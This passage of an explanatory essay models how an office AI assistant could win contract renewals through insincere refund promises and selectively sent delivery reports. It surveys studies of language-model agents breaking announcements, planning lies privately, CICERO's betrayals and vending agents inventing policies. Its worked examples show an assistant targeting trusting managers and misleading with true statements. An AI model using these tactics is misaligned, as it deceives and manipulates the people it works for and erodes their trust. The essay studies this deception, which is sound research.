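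Suppose renewing costs $3,000 more than the next best supplier, and the assistant promises a refund of $9,000. A manager with money to spare gains $6,000 if the refund arrives and loses $3,000 if it doesn't, so she should accept if she thinks the chance of getting it is above 3,000/9,000, or one in three. A manager on a tight budget would gain the same $6,000, but without the refund she would also have to cancel another order at a cost of $6,000. She would then lose $9,000 in total, so she should accept only if she thinks the chance is above 9,000/15,000, or three in five.

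If both managers think the assistant keeps about half its promises, the minimum Klass and Ayres would have courts read into a promise, only the manager with money to spare accepts. An assistant that has read both budgets can therefore make the offer only to her. A manager who is short of money is more tempted by a refund but may also be unable to risk not getting it, so the assistant has to know about the other order as well as the budget.

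Observing managers helps the assistant here because refused offers set it back. Suppose the assistant gains 10 points from a renewal and loses 6 from a refused offer, because the manager may mention it to the operator. If half of managers would accept the refund and half would refuse it, offering it to everyone earns an average of 2 points per manager. Offering it only to those who will accept raises the average to 5. If a refused offer lost the assistant more than 10 points, an assistant that couldn't tell the managers apart would do better to offer nothing.

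An assistant that doesn't plan to pay can also raise its offer at no cost. If the manager on a tight budget thinks there is a one-half chance that the assistant will pay, she accepts once her possible gain exceeds $9,000, which requires a refund of more than $12,000. An honest assistant would have to come up with the extra $3,000, but the only risk for a dishonest one is that the manager will find the larger sum harder to believe.

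### Repeated dealings

The manager and the assistant will probably deal with each other again, which gives the assistant a reason to keep its word. Suppose it gains b once by breaking a promise but loses v in every later round because she stops believing its offers. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the next round counts compared with this one. It is lower if the assistant cares little about the future or if there may be no next round. The total future loss is d × v + d² × v + … = d × v/(1 − d). The assistant is better off breaking the promise if b is larger than this sum, which is true when d is less than b/(b + v).

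If breaking the promise earns the assistant 2 points and the lost trust then loses it 1 point a month, d must be at least two-thirds for the assistant to keep its promise. When d is 0.9, the future loss is 9 points, so the assistant should keep the promise, but when d is 0.5, the loss is only 1 point, so it should break it.

Several features of AI systems could lower d or v. An operator who adjusts the assistant only according to each month's renewals gives it no reason to value later months, so its discount factor is zero. Replacing the assistant every few months has a similar effect. If the assistant sees in the manager's calendar that she is about to change jobs, it can expect no later rounds with her. Her trust suffers only if she notices the broken promise and blames the assistant. She will notice a missing refund, for example, but she may blame the supplier for refusing it. If she blames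 the assistant one time in four, the expected monthly loss falls from 1 point to 0.25, and the discount factor needed for honesty rises from 0.67 to 0.89.

Repeated dealings don't by themselves make an opening promise believable. Farrell and Rabin imagine two rival firms, one of which says, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." The deal sustains itself if both firms care enough about the future and each will go back to normal output once the other cheats. But a firm that plans to cheat would make the same proposal as a pretended agreement, because it profits for one period while its rival holds back. According to Farrell and Rabin, this would stop being attractive only if the punishment left the cheat sufficiently worse off than if the two had never cooperated.

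### Three good reports out of five

The effect of the delivery reports depends on how the manager interprets the missing ones. Suppose she starts with an even chance that the supplier is reliable. A reliable supplier delivers on time 80 per cent of the time and an unreliable one 40 per cent. Three on-time deliveries have a probability of 0.8³ = 0.512 if the supplier is reliable and 0.4³ = 0.064 if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, which updates a belief in proportion to how well each possibility predicts the evidence, her estimate rises to 0.512/(0.512 + 0.064), or 0.89. With all five reports, two of which show late deliveries, the probabilities are 0.512 × 0.2² and 0.064 × 0.6², and her estimate is 0.47. If she renews only when the supplier is at least twice as likely to be reliable as not, she would renew on the three reports but not on all five.

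A sceptical manager can correct for the selection if she knows that five reports exist, that the assistant cannot forge them, and that it chooses which ones to send to get her to renew. If all five were good, the assistant would send all five, so if she receives four, she can infer that the fifth is bad. With four good reports, the assistant still sends all four, because sending three would make the supplier look worse than it is. By the same reasoning, if she receives three good reports, she can infer that the other two are bad, and her estimate is 0.47, the same as if she had read them.

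Economists call this result unravelling, and it comes from 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) explains that their approach assumes people can withhold information but not lie, whereas cheap talk lets them say anything. The ban on lying helps the listener a great deal. Because the assistant always wants a renewal, she learns nothing from its opinion of the supplier, which is cheap talk, but she can work out everything it knows from which genuine reports it chooses to show her.

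This depends on what the manager knows. Her estimate after receiving the same three reports varies widely with her assumptions:

| What she assumes about the three good reports | Estimated chance that the supplier is reliable |
|---|---|
| They are the only reports, or a random sample | 0.89 |
| Five exist, and the assistant sends exactly three good ones whenever it can | 0.75 |
| There is an even chance that only three exist; otherwise five exist and the assistant sent every good one | 0.71 |
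| Five exist, and the assistant sent every good one | 0.47 |

In the second row, a limit on length gives the assistant an excuse for leaving reports out. The manager knows that it chose which reports to include, but it would have sent the same message about a supplier with five good ones. In the third row, she can't be sure that the assistant had anything to withhold. An assistant that can see whether she has opened the delivery folder can tell which row she is probably in, and it gains nothing by withholding reports from a manager in the last row.

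She must also know which way the assistant is biased, and a covert goal hides this from her. Silence can also be uninformative when senders prefer it whatever they know. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing, and Rayco will pay her less once she tells it which. Sally wants to stay silent whichever task it is, so Rayco learns nothing about the answer from her silence.

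Kartik's model falls between cheap talk and verifiable disclosure. The sender can lie but faces a penalty for statements far from the truth. A language model might be in a similar position if its developers trained it not to make false statements and an operator then scored it on renewals. It would face a much smaller penalty for omitting information than for reporting it falsely.

### Persuading a fully rational judge

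Selective information can work on a rational person who knows what the sender wants, despite the unravelling argument. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that this is possible if the sender fixes how information will be produced before learning the result.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge wants the correct verdict. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. Without any evidence the judge always acquits, and with a perfect investigation she convicts 30 per cent. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Of every 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones look guilty. A defendant who looks guilty has an even chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict.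 She therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, even though she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty and understands how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation.

Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's beliefs average out to the 30 per cent she began with. In 40 of 100 cases, the prosecutor makes her certain of innocence, which loses him no convictions because she would have acquitted anyway. He can then raise her belief in guilt to one half in the other 60. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a car salesman who tells some customers that a car isn't for them and becomes more credible to the rest. An office assistant could gain credibility in the same way by sometimes advising against a renewal.

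The judge isn't harmed in this example. Acquitting everyone would give her the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100. With the prosecutor's investigation, she acquits 40 innocent people and convicts 30 guilty ones, so she is also right in 70. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if real-world persuasion systematically harms people, this suggests that the people harmed are not fully rational.

All this depends on the prosecutor's commitment to report honestly whatever the investigation finds, including evidence of innocence. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that assuming such commitment is often reasonable. In the United States, the Supreme Court requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Schools commit to coarse grading policies, and medical researchers must register clinical trials in advance for a major journal to consider the trials. The office assistant has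 made no such commitment, because it reads the five reports and then decides which to send. An operator could create one by fixing a selection rule in the software and telling the managers the rule.

Suppose an operator did this, only half of the suppliers were reliable, the assistant could find out which ones, and the manager renewed a contract whenever the chance that the supplier was reliable was at least two in three. The assistant would win the most renewals by recommending every reliable supplier and half of the unreliable ones. Two out of three recommended suppliers would then be reliable, so the manager would follow every recommendation and renew 75 per cent of contracts.

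Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender without commitment can't do better than this against a rational receiver. That limit doesn't hold for a trusting receiver. A manager who took a single good report at face value would put the chance of reliability at two in three and renew. Almost all reliable suppliers, and 92 per cent of unreliable ones, have at least one on-time delivery out of five. The assistant would therefore win about 96 per cent of renewals by sending her one good report whenever it had one. It would need no commitment and no false statements, as long as she didn't ask about the other reports.

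Kamenica and Gentzkow distinguish two ways of getting someone to act. Incentives change what the person gains from an action, and persuasion changes what the person believes. The manager responds to a pretended agreement as she would to an incentive, but since no refund is coming, the assistant has changed only her beliefs.

### What a persuader gains by knowing the receiver

The prosecutor's success depends on precise knowledge of the judge and the case. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) replaces him with an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't know what share of defendants are guilty, although the judge does. In the original example, if the true share is 20 per cent and the prosecutor designs the investigation for 30, a defendant who looks guilty has only a 37 per cent chance of being guilty, so the judge convicts nobody.

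Robertson extends the example to a judge who especially dislikes convicting the innocent, and notes that the result depends on the prosecutor knowing exactly how strong this dislike is. With Robertson's payoffs, if the judge loses twice as much from a wrongful conviction as she gains from a correct verdict, she will convict only if the chance of guilt is at least 75 per cent. The best investigation then leads to convictions in 40 per cent of cases instead of 60. A prosecutor who kept the original design would get no convictions, because it never raises the judge's belief in guilt above one half.

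Suppose half of the managers in the office renew when a supplier has at least a two-in-three chance of being reliable, while the other half need at least a four-in-five chance. An assistant that can't tell the managers apart does best if it follows a rule strict enough for the cautious ones and recommends every reliable supplier and a quarter of the unreliable ones. It then wins 62.5 per cent of renewals. If it knows each manager's standard, it can keep that rule for the cautious managers and use the looser rule for the others, from whom it wins 75 per cent of renewals. Its average rises to about 69 per cent.

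The gain of six percentage points is modest, partly because the assistant could already satisfy everyone by being strict. In the refund example, observation raised the assistant's average from 2 points to 5, because a refused offer did damage. The benefit of observing people therefore depends on how much they differ and how much damage a wrong guess does. These results are calculated from invented numbers, so researchers have to measure what real AI systems gain from personal information.

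Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a receiver with private information. The sender must then average over everything she might know, because the same message may or may not convince her depending on that information. Reading her mail would remove some of this uncertainty. The paper also notes that the judge would benefit from gathering even a little more evidence after the investigation pointed to guilt. The investigation that is best for the prosecutor leaves her exactly undecided, so a small additional fact can change the verdict. A call to the colleague who complained about late deliveries might likewise change the manager's decision.

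### How people treat promises

Farrell and Rabin concede that people seem to lie less, and question each other less, than game theory suggests they should. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, tested both tendencies at the University of California, Santa Barbara, with a game that two strangers play once. Player A can stay out, in which case both get $5, or join. If A joins, player B can keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. If B rolls, B gets $10, and A gets $12 unless the die comes up 1, in which case A gets nothing. A never learns whether B rolled, so an A who gets nothing can't tell whether B kept the $14 or the die came up 1.

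A selfish B never rolls, so a rational A who expects a selfish B stays out. Messages should make no difference. In some sessions B could first write A a message in free form. The experimenters also ran a version in which staying out paid $7 each:

| | A joined | B chose to roll |
|---|---|---|
| $5 for staying out, no messages | 56% | 44% |
| $5 for staying out, B could write | 74% | 67% |
| $7 for staying out, no messages | 23% | 25% |
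| $7 for staying out, B could write | 47% | 49% |

When A could write to B instead, neither rate changed significantly.

The acceptance rule fits this game. If B rolls, A can expect $10 on average. If staying out pays $5, A stands to gain or lose $5 by joining, so A should join if the chance of a roll is above 0.5. If staying out pays $7, A stands to gain $3 or lose $7, and the threshold rises to 0.7. After a promise to roll, 92 per cent of As joined in the $5 version and 67 per cent in the $7 version. Joining was a good bet on average, because 75 and 83 per cent of promisers, respectively, kept their word. Without a promise, half of As joined in the $5 version and 28 per cent in the $7 version.

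Across both versions, 10 of the 48 Bs who made a promise did not roll. We can't tell from their choices alone how many had planned this when they wrote. Because Bs chose whether to promise, those who already meant to roll may have been more likely to promise, so the difference between promisers and others may not be entirely due to the promises. The difference between sessions with and without messages is better evidence that communication itself changed behaviour.

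Charness and Dufwenberg explain the results by guilt aversion, the idea that people feel worse about letting someone down the more they think that person expects of them. Rolling costs B $4. If B thinks that A considers a roll certain, not rolling disappoints A by $10. If B thinks A gives it a one in five chance, the disappointment is only $2. A promise raises A's expectations and so makes it harder for B to take the $14. In every version, Bs who rolled thought that As expected more of them than Bs who did not roll. In the $5 version with messages from B, those who rolled put As' expectations at 73 per cent on average, and those who did not put them at 45 per cent.

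*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* later tested whether people had kept their promises only because of how they would look to the experimenters. Its double-blind experiment got results statistically indistinguishable from the original ones. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, disputes the role of guilt. In his experiment, changes in what people thought others expected could not account for the effect of promises, and he concludes that people want to keep their word for its own sake. On either explanation, a promise is credible because the person who makes it has something like a conscience.

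This is a problem for the manager if her trust in promises comes from dealing with people. Across Charness and Dufwenberg's two versions, 79 per cent of promisers rolled. If she assumed that an assistant would be as reliable, she would accept the refund offer even on a tight budget, when she needs at least a 0.6 chance that it will keep its promise. But nothing guarantees that a language model feels guilt or prefers to keep its word, so researchers have had to test its promises separately.

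The wording of a promise seems to matter too. In *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008), players could send only a ready-made promise or nothing, and they behaved much as if no messages were possible. An assistant that wrote "refund promised" to everyone might therefore achieve little. Free-form messages did work, however, and language models write fluent, personal ones at almost no cost.

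### How people treat silence and misleading truths

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people see through selective disclosure, using a simple game between a sender with private information and a receiver. The theory of unravelling predicts that senders will disclose almost everything, because receivers should treat silence as a bad sign. In the experiment, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. They withheld more when they expected receivers to react mildly, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had left out.

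This failure is especially relevant to the manager because receivers were too trusting when they didn't get repeated feedback. She may eventually find out whether the supplier is reliable, but she won't learn that the assistant withheld reports unless somebody shows them to her. She could renew with one bad supplier after another and blame bad luck. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure recommends that policymakers help customers understand what silence means. The simplest way to help the manager would be to add a line to the message stating that five reports exist and that it contains three.

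Misleading true statements carry more risk for the person who makes them. *Artful Paltering* (Todd Rogers and co-authors, 2017) reports two pilot studies and six experiments on them. Many negotiators preferred misleading truths to outright lies, and those who used them tended to get better terms than those who were candid. But they were also more likely to end without a deal, and their reputations suffered when the other side found out. They defended their statements as true, while the people they had misled judged them by the false impression. A manager who discovered the two late deliveries would probably do the same, however accurate the three reports were.

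## Simulations in which AI models promise, bargain and withhold

Most people in Charness and Dufwenberg's experiments kept their promises, whether out of guilt or because they dislike breaking their word. Researchers have had language models play similar games, mostly with other models, to find out whether they do the same. They record what a model announces, what it then does and, in some designs, what it wrote in a private plan beforehand. These games don't show how a manager would respond to a false refund offer.

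### Announcements that the experimenters chose

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six one-shot games. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B. Each model read the rules, its own public announcement and those of two to four other players, and then chose its action in private. The other players existed only as text in the prompt. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

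Some of these departures were harmless or even helpful. In one game, three fishers share a lake, and each may catch up to five fish. If they catch more than nine in total, the lake collapses and they all get nothing. Suppose the model announces a catch of two and the others announce four each. If everyone keeps their word, the total is ten and the lake collapses. If the model instead catches one fish, it breaks its word but saves the lake, and all three are better off.

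Shi and colleagues therefore sorted the broken announcements by who gained from them. Models broke their word 72.9 per cent of the time on average when they could gain by it without harming the group, and 38.4 per cent of the time when they could gain at the group's expense. The refund offer resembles the second kind of case, so the lower figure is more relevant to the office than the headline rate.

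The design has a more serious flaw for anyone interested in pretended agreements. The experimenters assigned the announcements, and the prompt told the model what it had "publicly announced", so the model had no opportunity to make an insincere announcement itself. The experiment therefore measures commitment breaking, which means acting against an announcement, whether or not one planned to. The experimenters chose this design so that every model would face the same choices. They argue that a model that breaks an assigned commitment would probably break its own too. That is plausible, but a model might also be less likely to keep a commitment it didn't write.

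The overall rate should also be compared with that of a model that ignores its own announcements. The experimenters combined every possible announcement by the model with every situation the other players could create. A model that ignored its announcement would therefore contradict it in half of the scenarios in the three games with two options and five-sixths of those in the three games with six options, or 66.7 per cent overall. GPT-5-mini's overall rate was also 66.7 per cent, and its rate in each game was 50 or 83 per cent, matching that baseline. The average for all nine models is lower, which suggests that the announcements had some influence on the others.

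According to the paper, models usually break promises without saying so. GPT-5.1 rated 20,428 explanations that models gave for actions that contradicted their announcements. In about 54 per cent of them, the model either didn't mention the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging the change. However, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano produced more than two-fifths of these cases. Only four of the nine models failed to acknowledge the change in more than half of their explanations, and Qwen3-235B failed to do so in 21 per cent.

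The explanations are not very reliable evidence of what a model was doing, either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once made up a strategic motive for an announcement that the experimenters had chosen: "I publicly announced 0 to encourage others to catch more". In another case, Qwen3-30B explained why it should keep its promise to catch no fish, but its recorded action was to catch five.

### What the models had planned

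Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, let the models write their own announcements. Groups of five agents, run on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan that included its intended action. The agents then announced their intentions in turn, read all the announcements and chose their actions privately. After each round, they saw what everyone had done and rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and the software included these ratings in the next planning prompt.

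An agent comes close to a pretended agreement when it plans one action in its private notes, announces another and then carries out its plan. An agent that changed its mind only after hearing the others wasn't pretending. The table gives the share of announcements that agents broke when all five used the same model. The figures in brackets give the share of those breaks that were already in the agent's private plan.

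| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma: diners split a bill equally | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| El Farol Bar: the bar is pleasant only if fewer than half go | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons: the lake collapses if the group overfishes | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma: someone must volunteer or everyone loses | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
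| Public Goods: players pay into a shared pool | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest Link: the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

When agents broke their word almost every time, they had nearly always stated in the plan that they would. None of the models was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0 per cent in one game to 61.9 per cent in another, so a test in a single game would be weak evidence of how often a model makes false promises elsewhere. The paper's conclusion gives a range of 0 to 98.6 per cent "for the same model", but the lower figure is Claude's and the upper one is Llama's.

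Claude's perfect record came in the Weakest Link game, in which each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and the lowest effort sets everyone's reward. Players do best if they all choose 5, so they have little reason to mislead each other. Claude agents all chose 5 and earned the maximum of $5 in every round. The other models had the same shared interests, but GPT-5.2 agents earned $0.62 on average and Llama agents $2.44.

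In the Volunteer's Dilemma, broken announcements can do harm even when agents didn't plan to break them. A player who volunteers gets nothing, and a player who doesn't gets $1 if someone else volunteers and loses $5 if nobody does. In the first round, about 60 per cent of Claude agents and 98 per cent of Llama agents announced that they would volunteer. No agent volunteered, so each lost $5. Over all ten rounds, more than half of the announcements that Claude agents broke had matched their private plans. The agents seem to have meant those announcements and then decided, perhaps after hearing that others would volunteer, that they didn't need to.

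Agents also announced something other than what they had planned and then followed through on the announcement, as Atlas did. Claude agents did this in 22 per cent of cases in the El Farol Bar game. Anyone who compared only announcements and actions would count these cases as honest. Researchers can also compare plans with announcements to look for pretended agreements outside games, if the system records its plans.

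The plans are only text that the model generated, and Shi and colleagues warn that they may not reflect the computation that produced the action. The software also showed each agent its plan again before the agent announced and before it acted, so the close match between plans and actions may be partly due to agents following their own notes. The finding would still be relevant to the office, because an assistant with saved notes works in much the same way.

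### False announcements that exploited nobody

In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners share the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the person who eats it and adds $8 to the bill, while a cheap dish is worth $5 and adds $2. Switching to the expensive dish gives a diner another $5 of enjoyment and raises each person's share by only $1.20. A selfish diner therefore orders the expensive dish whatever the others do. If all five order it, each has a net gain of $2, compared with $3 if they all order the cheap dish.

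GPT-5.2 agents usually announced that they would order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. Because they all did this, they earned $2 each. Llama agents broke their announcements about as often, but they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, earning $2.99 on average. Keeping their word would have left the GPT-5.2 agents better off and the Llama agents worse off. Judged only by how often they broke their announcements, the two groups would seem almost equally dishonest.

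Despite this, the Llama agents gave each other an average trust rating of only 1.07, where 1 means that the other player "will definitely defect/lie". The rating was a fair judgement of the announcements but a very poor prediction of harm. Llama-3.3-70B, an older model, behaved similarly in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*. Whenever the experimenters assigned it to announce that it would order the expensive dish, it ordered the cheap one. Five of the other eight models ordered the expensive dish every time they were assigned to announce the cheap one.

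These cases matter for the definition of deception as well as for the count. A Llama agent that announces the expensive dish may still give the others a false belief about what it will do. But it takes nothing from them, and it isn't clear that it is trying to achieve anything with the announcement. The false refund offer, by contrast, is meant to win the renewal.

### Ten rounds with the same partners

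In the theory of repeated dealings, an agent should keep its word if breaking it would lose enough future trust. Some agents did become more honest. In the Diner's Dilemma, every Claude agent broke its announcement in the first round, but only 6 per cent did in the second, and the rate stayed below 30 per cent after that.

In the Public Goods game, each player starts with five tokens and decides how many to put into a pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.5 and divide it equally. Almost all GPT-5.2 and Claude agents broke their first announcements, but by the tenth round only 5 per cent of GPT-5.2 agents and 8 per cent of Claude agents broke theirs.

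Both models had become honest about what they would contribute, but this didn't necessarily mean they would cooperate. GPT-5.2 agents had mostly learned to announce truthfully that they would contribute almost nothing. By the end, they were earning 5.03 tokens each, hardly more than the 5 they would have if nobody contributed. Claude's earnings rose from 5 tokens to 6.07, which implies an average contribution of about two tokens.

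Other agents showed no such improvement. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90 per cent of its announcements in every round of the Diner's Dilemma, although the other agents had almost stopped trusting it. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, the share it broke rose from 10 per cent to about a third. Repeated dealings did not reliably make these models do what they had announced, even with partners that remembered the models' past behaviour.

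The experimenters also mixed the models. When one Llama agent ordered dinner with four GPT-5.2 agents and announced first, it earned $0.82 a round while they earned $2.37. With four Claude agents, it earned $0.02 while they earned $2.62. Shi and colleagues argue that Llama treats announcements as commitments, whereas the other two models treat them as non-binding. On this reading, the other agents say they will order the cheap dish, Llama believes them and orders it, and they then order the expensive one at Llama's expense.

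The payoffs fit this explanation only partly. They imply that Llama ordered the cheap dish in about three rounds out of ten with GPT-5.2, which broke 79 per cent of its announcements, and in about half of the rounds with Claude, which broke only 14 per cent and mostly told the truth about its plan to order the expensive dish. False announcements may have cost Llama some money, but they can't explain all of its losses. When two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, Llama even earned $2.85 more per round.

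When Claude and GPT-5.2 played the dining game together, neither gained at the other's expense. At first, both announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, but by the fourth round they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to about 4. They still earned only $2 each because both kept ordering the expensive dish.

### When a false message pays

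Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, tested more directly whether models make false statements because they benefit from it. The 18 models were mostly older and included GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and several versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. Each model chose option A or B, then wrote a message in its own words to another player who had yet to choose. If a model picked A and then wrote that it had picked B, the message was false when written, so a later change of mind could not explain the mismatch.

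The main game was Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so a player can gain by misleading the opponent. Taylor and Bergen compared this with a game in which nobody could win points and a version in which the opponent had already chosen. A false message could achieve nothing in either case. A researcher would make the same comparison by running the office assistant with and without its renewal score.

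Eleven of the 18 models misstated their choices significantly more often in Matching Pennies than in the game without points. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, this effect of changing the payoffs held for only four models: Claude 3 Opus, Gemma 3 12B, Magistral Small and Qwen 3 30B Thinking. Eleven models also misstated their choices more often when the message could still affect the opponent's choice. All 18 made some false statements, including in conditions where lying couldn't help them.

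Even in Matching Pennies, the highest rate of false messages was about 50 per cent. An opponent who knew that the messages were always false could reverse them, but if half are false, they reveal nothing, as the theory of cheap talk predicts for players with opposed interests. The 50 per cent rate might mean that the models were reasoning about what the opponent would believe, but Taylor and Bergen say they would need much stronger evidence to establish that.

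They also tested a version of the Stag Hunt, the game in which Artemis asks Calliope to hunt stag with her. In 244 trials, a model said it would take the risky cooperative option but then took the safe one, which is what Aumann worried Artemis might do after making her promise. The reverse happened in only 66 trials, 27 of them from one small and erratic model. The difference suggests that the mismatches were not just random errors.

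The reminder "Remember that lying is morally wrong" significantly reduced false messages in eight models. GPT-4 Turbo stopped sending them, while Llama 3 70B still sent them fairly often. An operator might therefore reduce false offers by adding one sentence to the assistant's instructions, but would have to test it on the model in use.

Models that did better on two separate reasoning tests also tended to be more sensitive to whether a false message would help. Versions of Qwen and Mistral with extra training in reasoning misstated their choices much more often in Matching Pennies than versions without it. But the versions also differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that better reasoning causes more deception. Within the Gemma family, larger models were not consistently more deceptive than smaller ones.

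### Declaring war on neighbours

None of these games lets agents investigate each other before they speak. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) built a simulation that varies what agents can observe and whether they can announce their intentions. In each run, 20 copies of GPT-5 mini manage industry and armed forces for up to 40 turns. Each can attack any of about five neighbours and take the industry of those with weaker forces. They also share a biosphere, and all lose if it runs out.

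In the first experiment, attacks almost tripled when agents could see their neighbours' resources. This fits the idea that observation helps an agent choose its targets, but part of the increase arose because most runs without the information ended early, when the agents exhausted the biosphere, leaving less time for attacks. The experimenters also ran each combination of settings only once. The average survival rate was the same with and without the information.

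The experimenters then let agents tell their neighbours whom they planned to attack next. This seems to have helped the group as a whole but left most of its members worse off. The share of runs that ended in extinction fell from 40 to 7 per cent, but attacks rose slightly, from 303 to 334 per run, and the share of agents that survived fell from 65 to 35 per cent.

Some agents made false declarations even when the prompt didn't say they were allowed to lie. False declarations became more common when the prompt did say so, but Bhandary and colleagues report that the increase was mainly in bluffing and diversion rather than direct backstabbing. Backstabbing is the closest of the three to a pretended agreement, because it betrays a neighbour that had reason to feel safe. A bluff about an attack may frighten a neighbour or keep it occupied.

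Permission to lie didn't make the groups less stable. Without records of past honesty, the share of agents that survived rose from 26 to 40 per cent when the prompt permitted lying. Survival was highest, at 47 per cent, when the prompt permitted lying and also told agents how truthful each neighbour had been. With these records, extinctions fell from 13 per cent to none. A manager could benefit from a similar record of which promises the assistant had kept.

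The experimenters had also falsely told the agents that green energy would replenish the biosphere, when it could only slow the damage. In a later test, the experimenters told agents each turn how much of the biosphere was left, and these agents used it up more slowly and lied less. All these results come from a single model in an unusual war game, so the direction of the effects is more informative than their size.

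### What the prompts asked for

In both sets of games by Shi and colleagues, the prompt included the instruction to "make a strategic decision to maximize your outcome". In *When Agents Lie*, the prompt also called for the agent's planned action and, separately, its public statement. A person given these instructions might reasonably conclude that bluffing was part of the game, as it is in poker. The same doubt applies to CICERO, an AI that negotiates with people in the board game Diplomacy, where players expect some promises to be false. The manager, however, has not agreed to rules that allow bluffing.

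The prompts also stated the exact payoff of every action. An office assistant would first have to work out that a false refund offer could win the renewal, and that it probably wouldn't face any consequences. But it might have months of mail to work from, whereas most of these models had only a page of rules. The games may therefore overstate how often an assistant would look for an opportunity to deceive, and provide little evidence of how well it would use one.

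Most importantly, no person had to decide whether to believe the announcements. The one-shot games had no other model to mislead either. The mixed-group experiments did, but Llama's willingness to order a cheap dish is poor evidence of how a manager would treat a refund offer. She can ask a colleague, put off the decision or remember a promise that the assistant broke last year. She may also trust the assistant more than another model would, because it keeps her calendar.

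### Misleading truths in bargaining and business

Announcement games test false statements about what an agent will do, so they don't cover withheld delivery reports. In a 2026 bargaining study, Miceli-Barone and co-authors tested five models for misleading truths and rated honesty from 0 to 4. Agents that had information the other side lacked scored close to 1, the level for statements that are misleading but technically true. The assistant's message about three punctual deliveries would also fall at that level.

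These agents nevertheless got the worse price. Rogers and his co-authors, by contrast, found that human negotiators who used misleading truths tended to get better terms than candid ones. A model's readiness to mislead is therefore weak evidence that misleading works. But when Miceli-Barone and co-authors trained agents on profit, they became better bargainers and less honest. An operator who trains an assistant on renewals could get the same result without asking for deception.

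Longer simulations are closer to ordinary work. Researchers at Harvard and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had 20 models run a simulated vending business. Their working paper reports that models refused refunds, invented policies and fixed prices. An invented policy is a false statement that may lead a customer to give up a valid claim. A refused refund is harder to classify, because a researcher would need the earlier messages and any notes to tell whether the model had promised the money insincerely.

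## Experiments in which people dealt with an AI

People had to decide whether to believe an AI when they played the board game Diplomacy against CICERO, which Meta presented in *Science* in 2022. In later experiments, models with hidden aims or one-sided instructions tried to change what people would buy, support or donate to. These experiments provide more evidence about one-sided information than about pretended agreements.

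### CICERO's promises

Diplomacy is set in Europe on the eve of the First World War. Seven players negotiate before each turn and then submit their orders. Agreements are not binding, so a player can promise to support a neighbour and attack it in the same turn. Players need allies early on because the powers start out roughly equal, but each wants to win alone, so alliances tend to break down.

CICERO, Meta's AI for the board game Diplomacy, had a planning component that chose moves and a language model that wrote messages based on them. If it was playing France and planned to send a fleet to Portugal, its messages were meant to reflect that move. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) recounts that in an online league it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game. Meta trained it on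 a "truthful" subset of its data, described it as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and claimed that it would never intentionally betray an ally.

*AI Deception* disputes these claims using game transcripts. In one case, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany they were ready to attack. In another case, it agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England instead. Playing Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with the person playing Russia and explained that it had expected Russia to betray it.

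Each promise may have been sincere when CICERO made it, with the planner finding better moves later. This is plausible for the demilitarised zone and the agreement with Russia, where an attack followed an agreement. In those cases CICERO broke its commitments but did not necessarily pretend to agree. The explanation is less plausible for the promise to England about the North Sea, because CICERO made it after arranging the attack with Germany. *AI Deception* argues that a change of mind therefore can't explain that promise.

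This sequence of messages is the best evidence of a pretended agreement in CICERO's games, but it isn't conclusive. The transcripts show the order of the messages, but not which moves the planner had chosen when CICERO sent each one. A log of those plans would settle the question. Without one, a planner that switched back and forth between attacking and defending could in principle have produced the same sequence.

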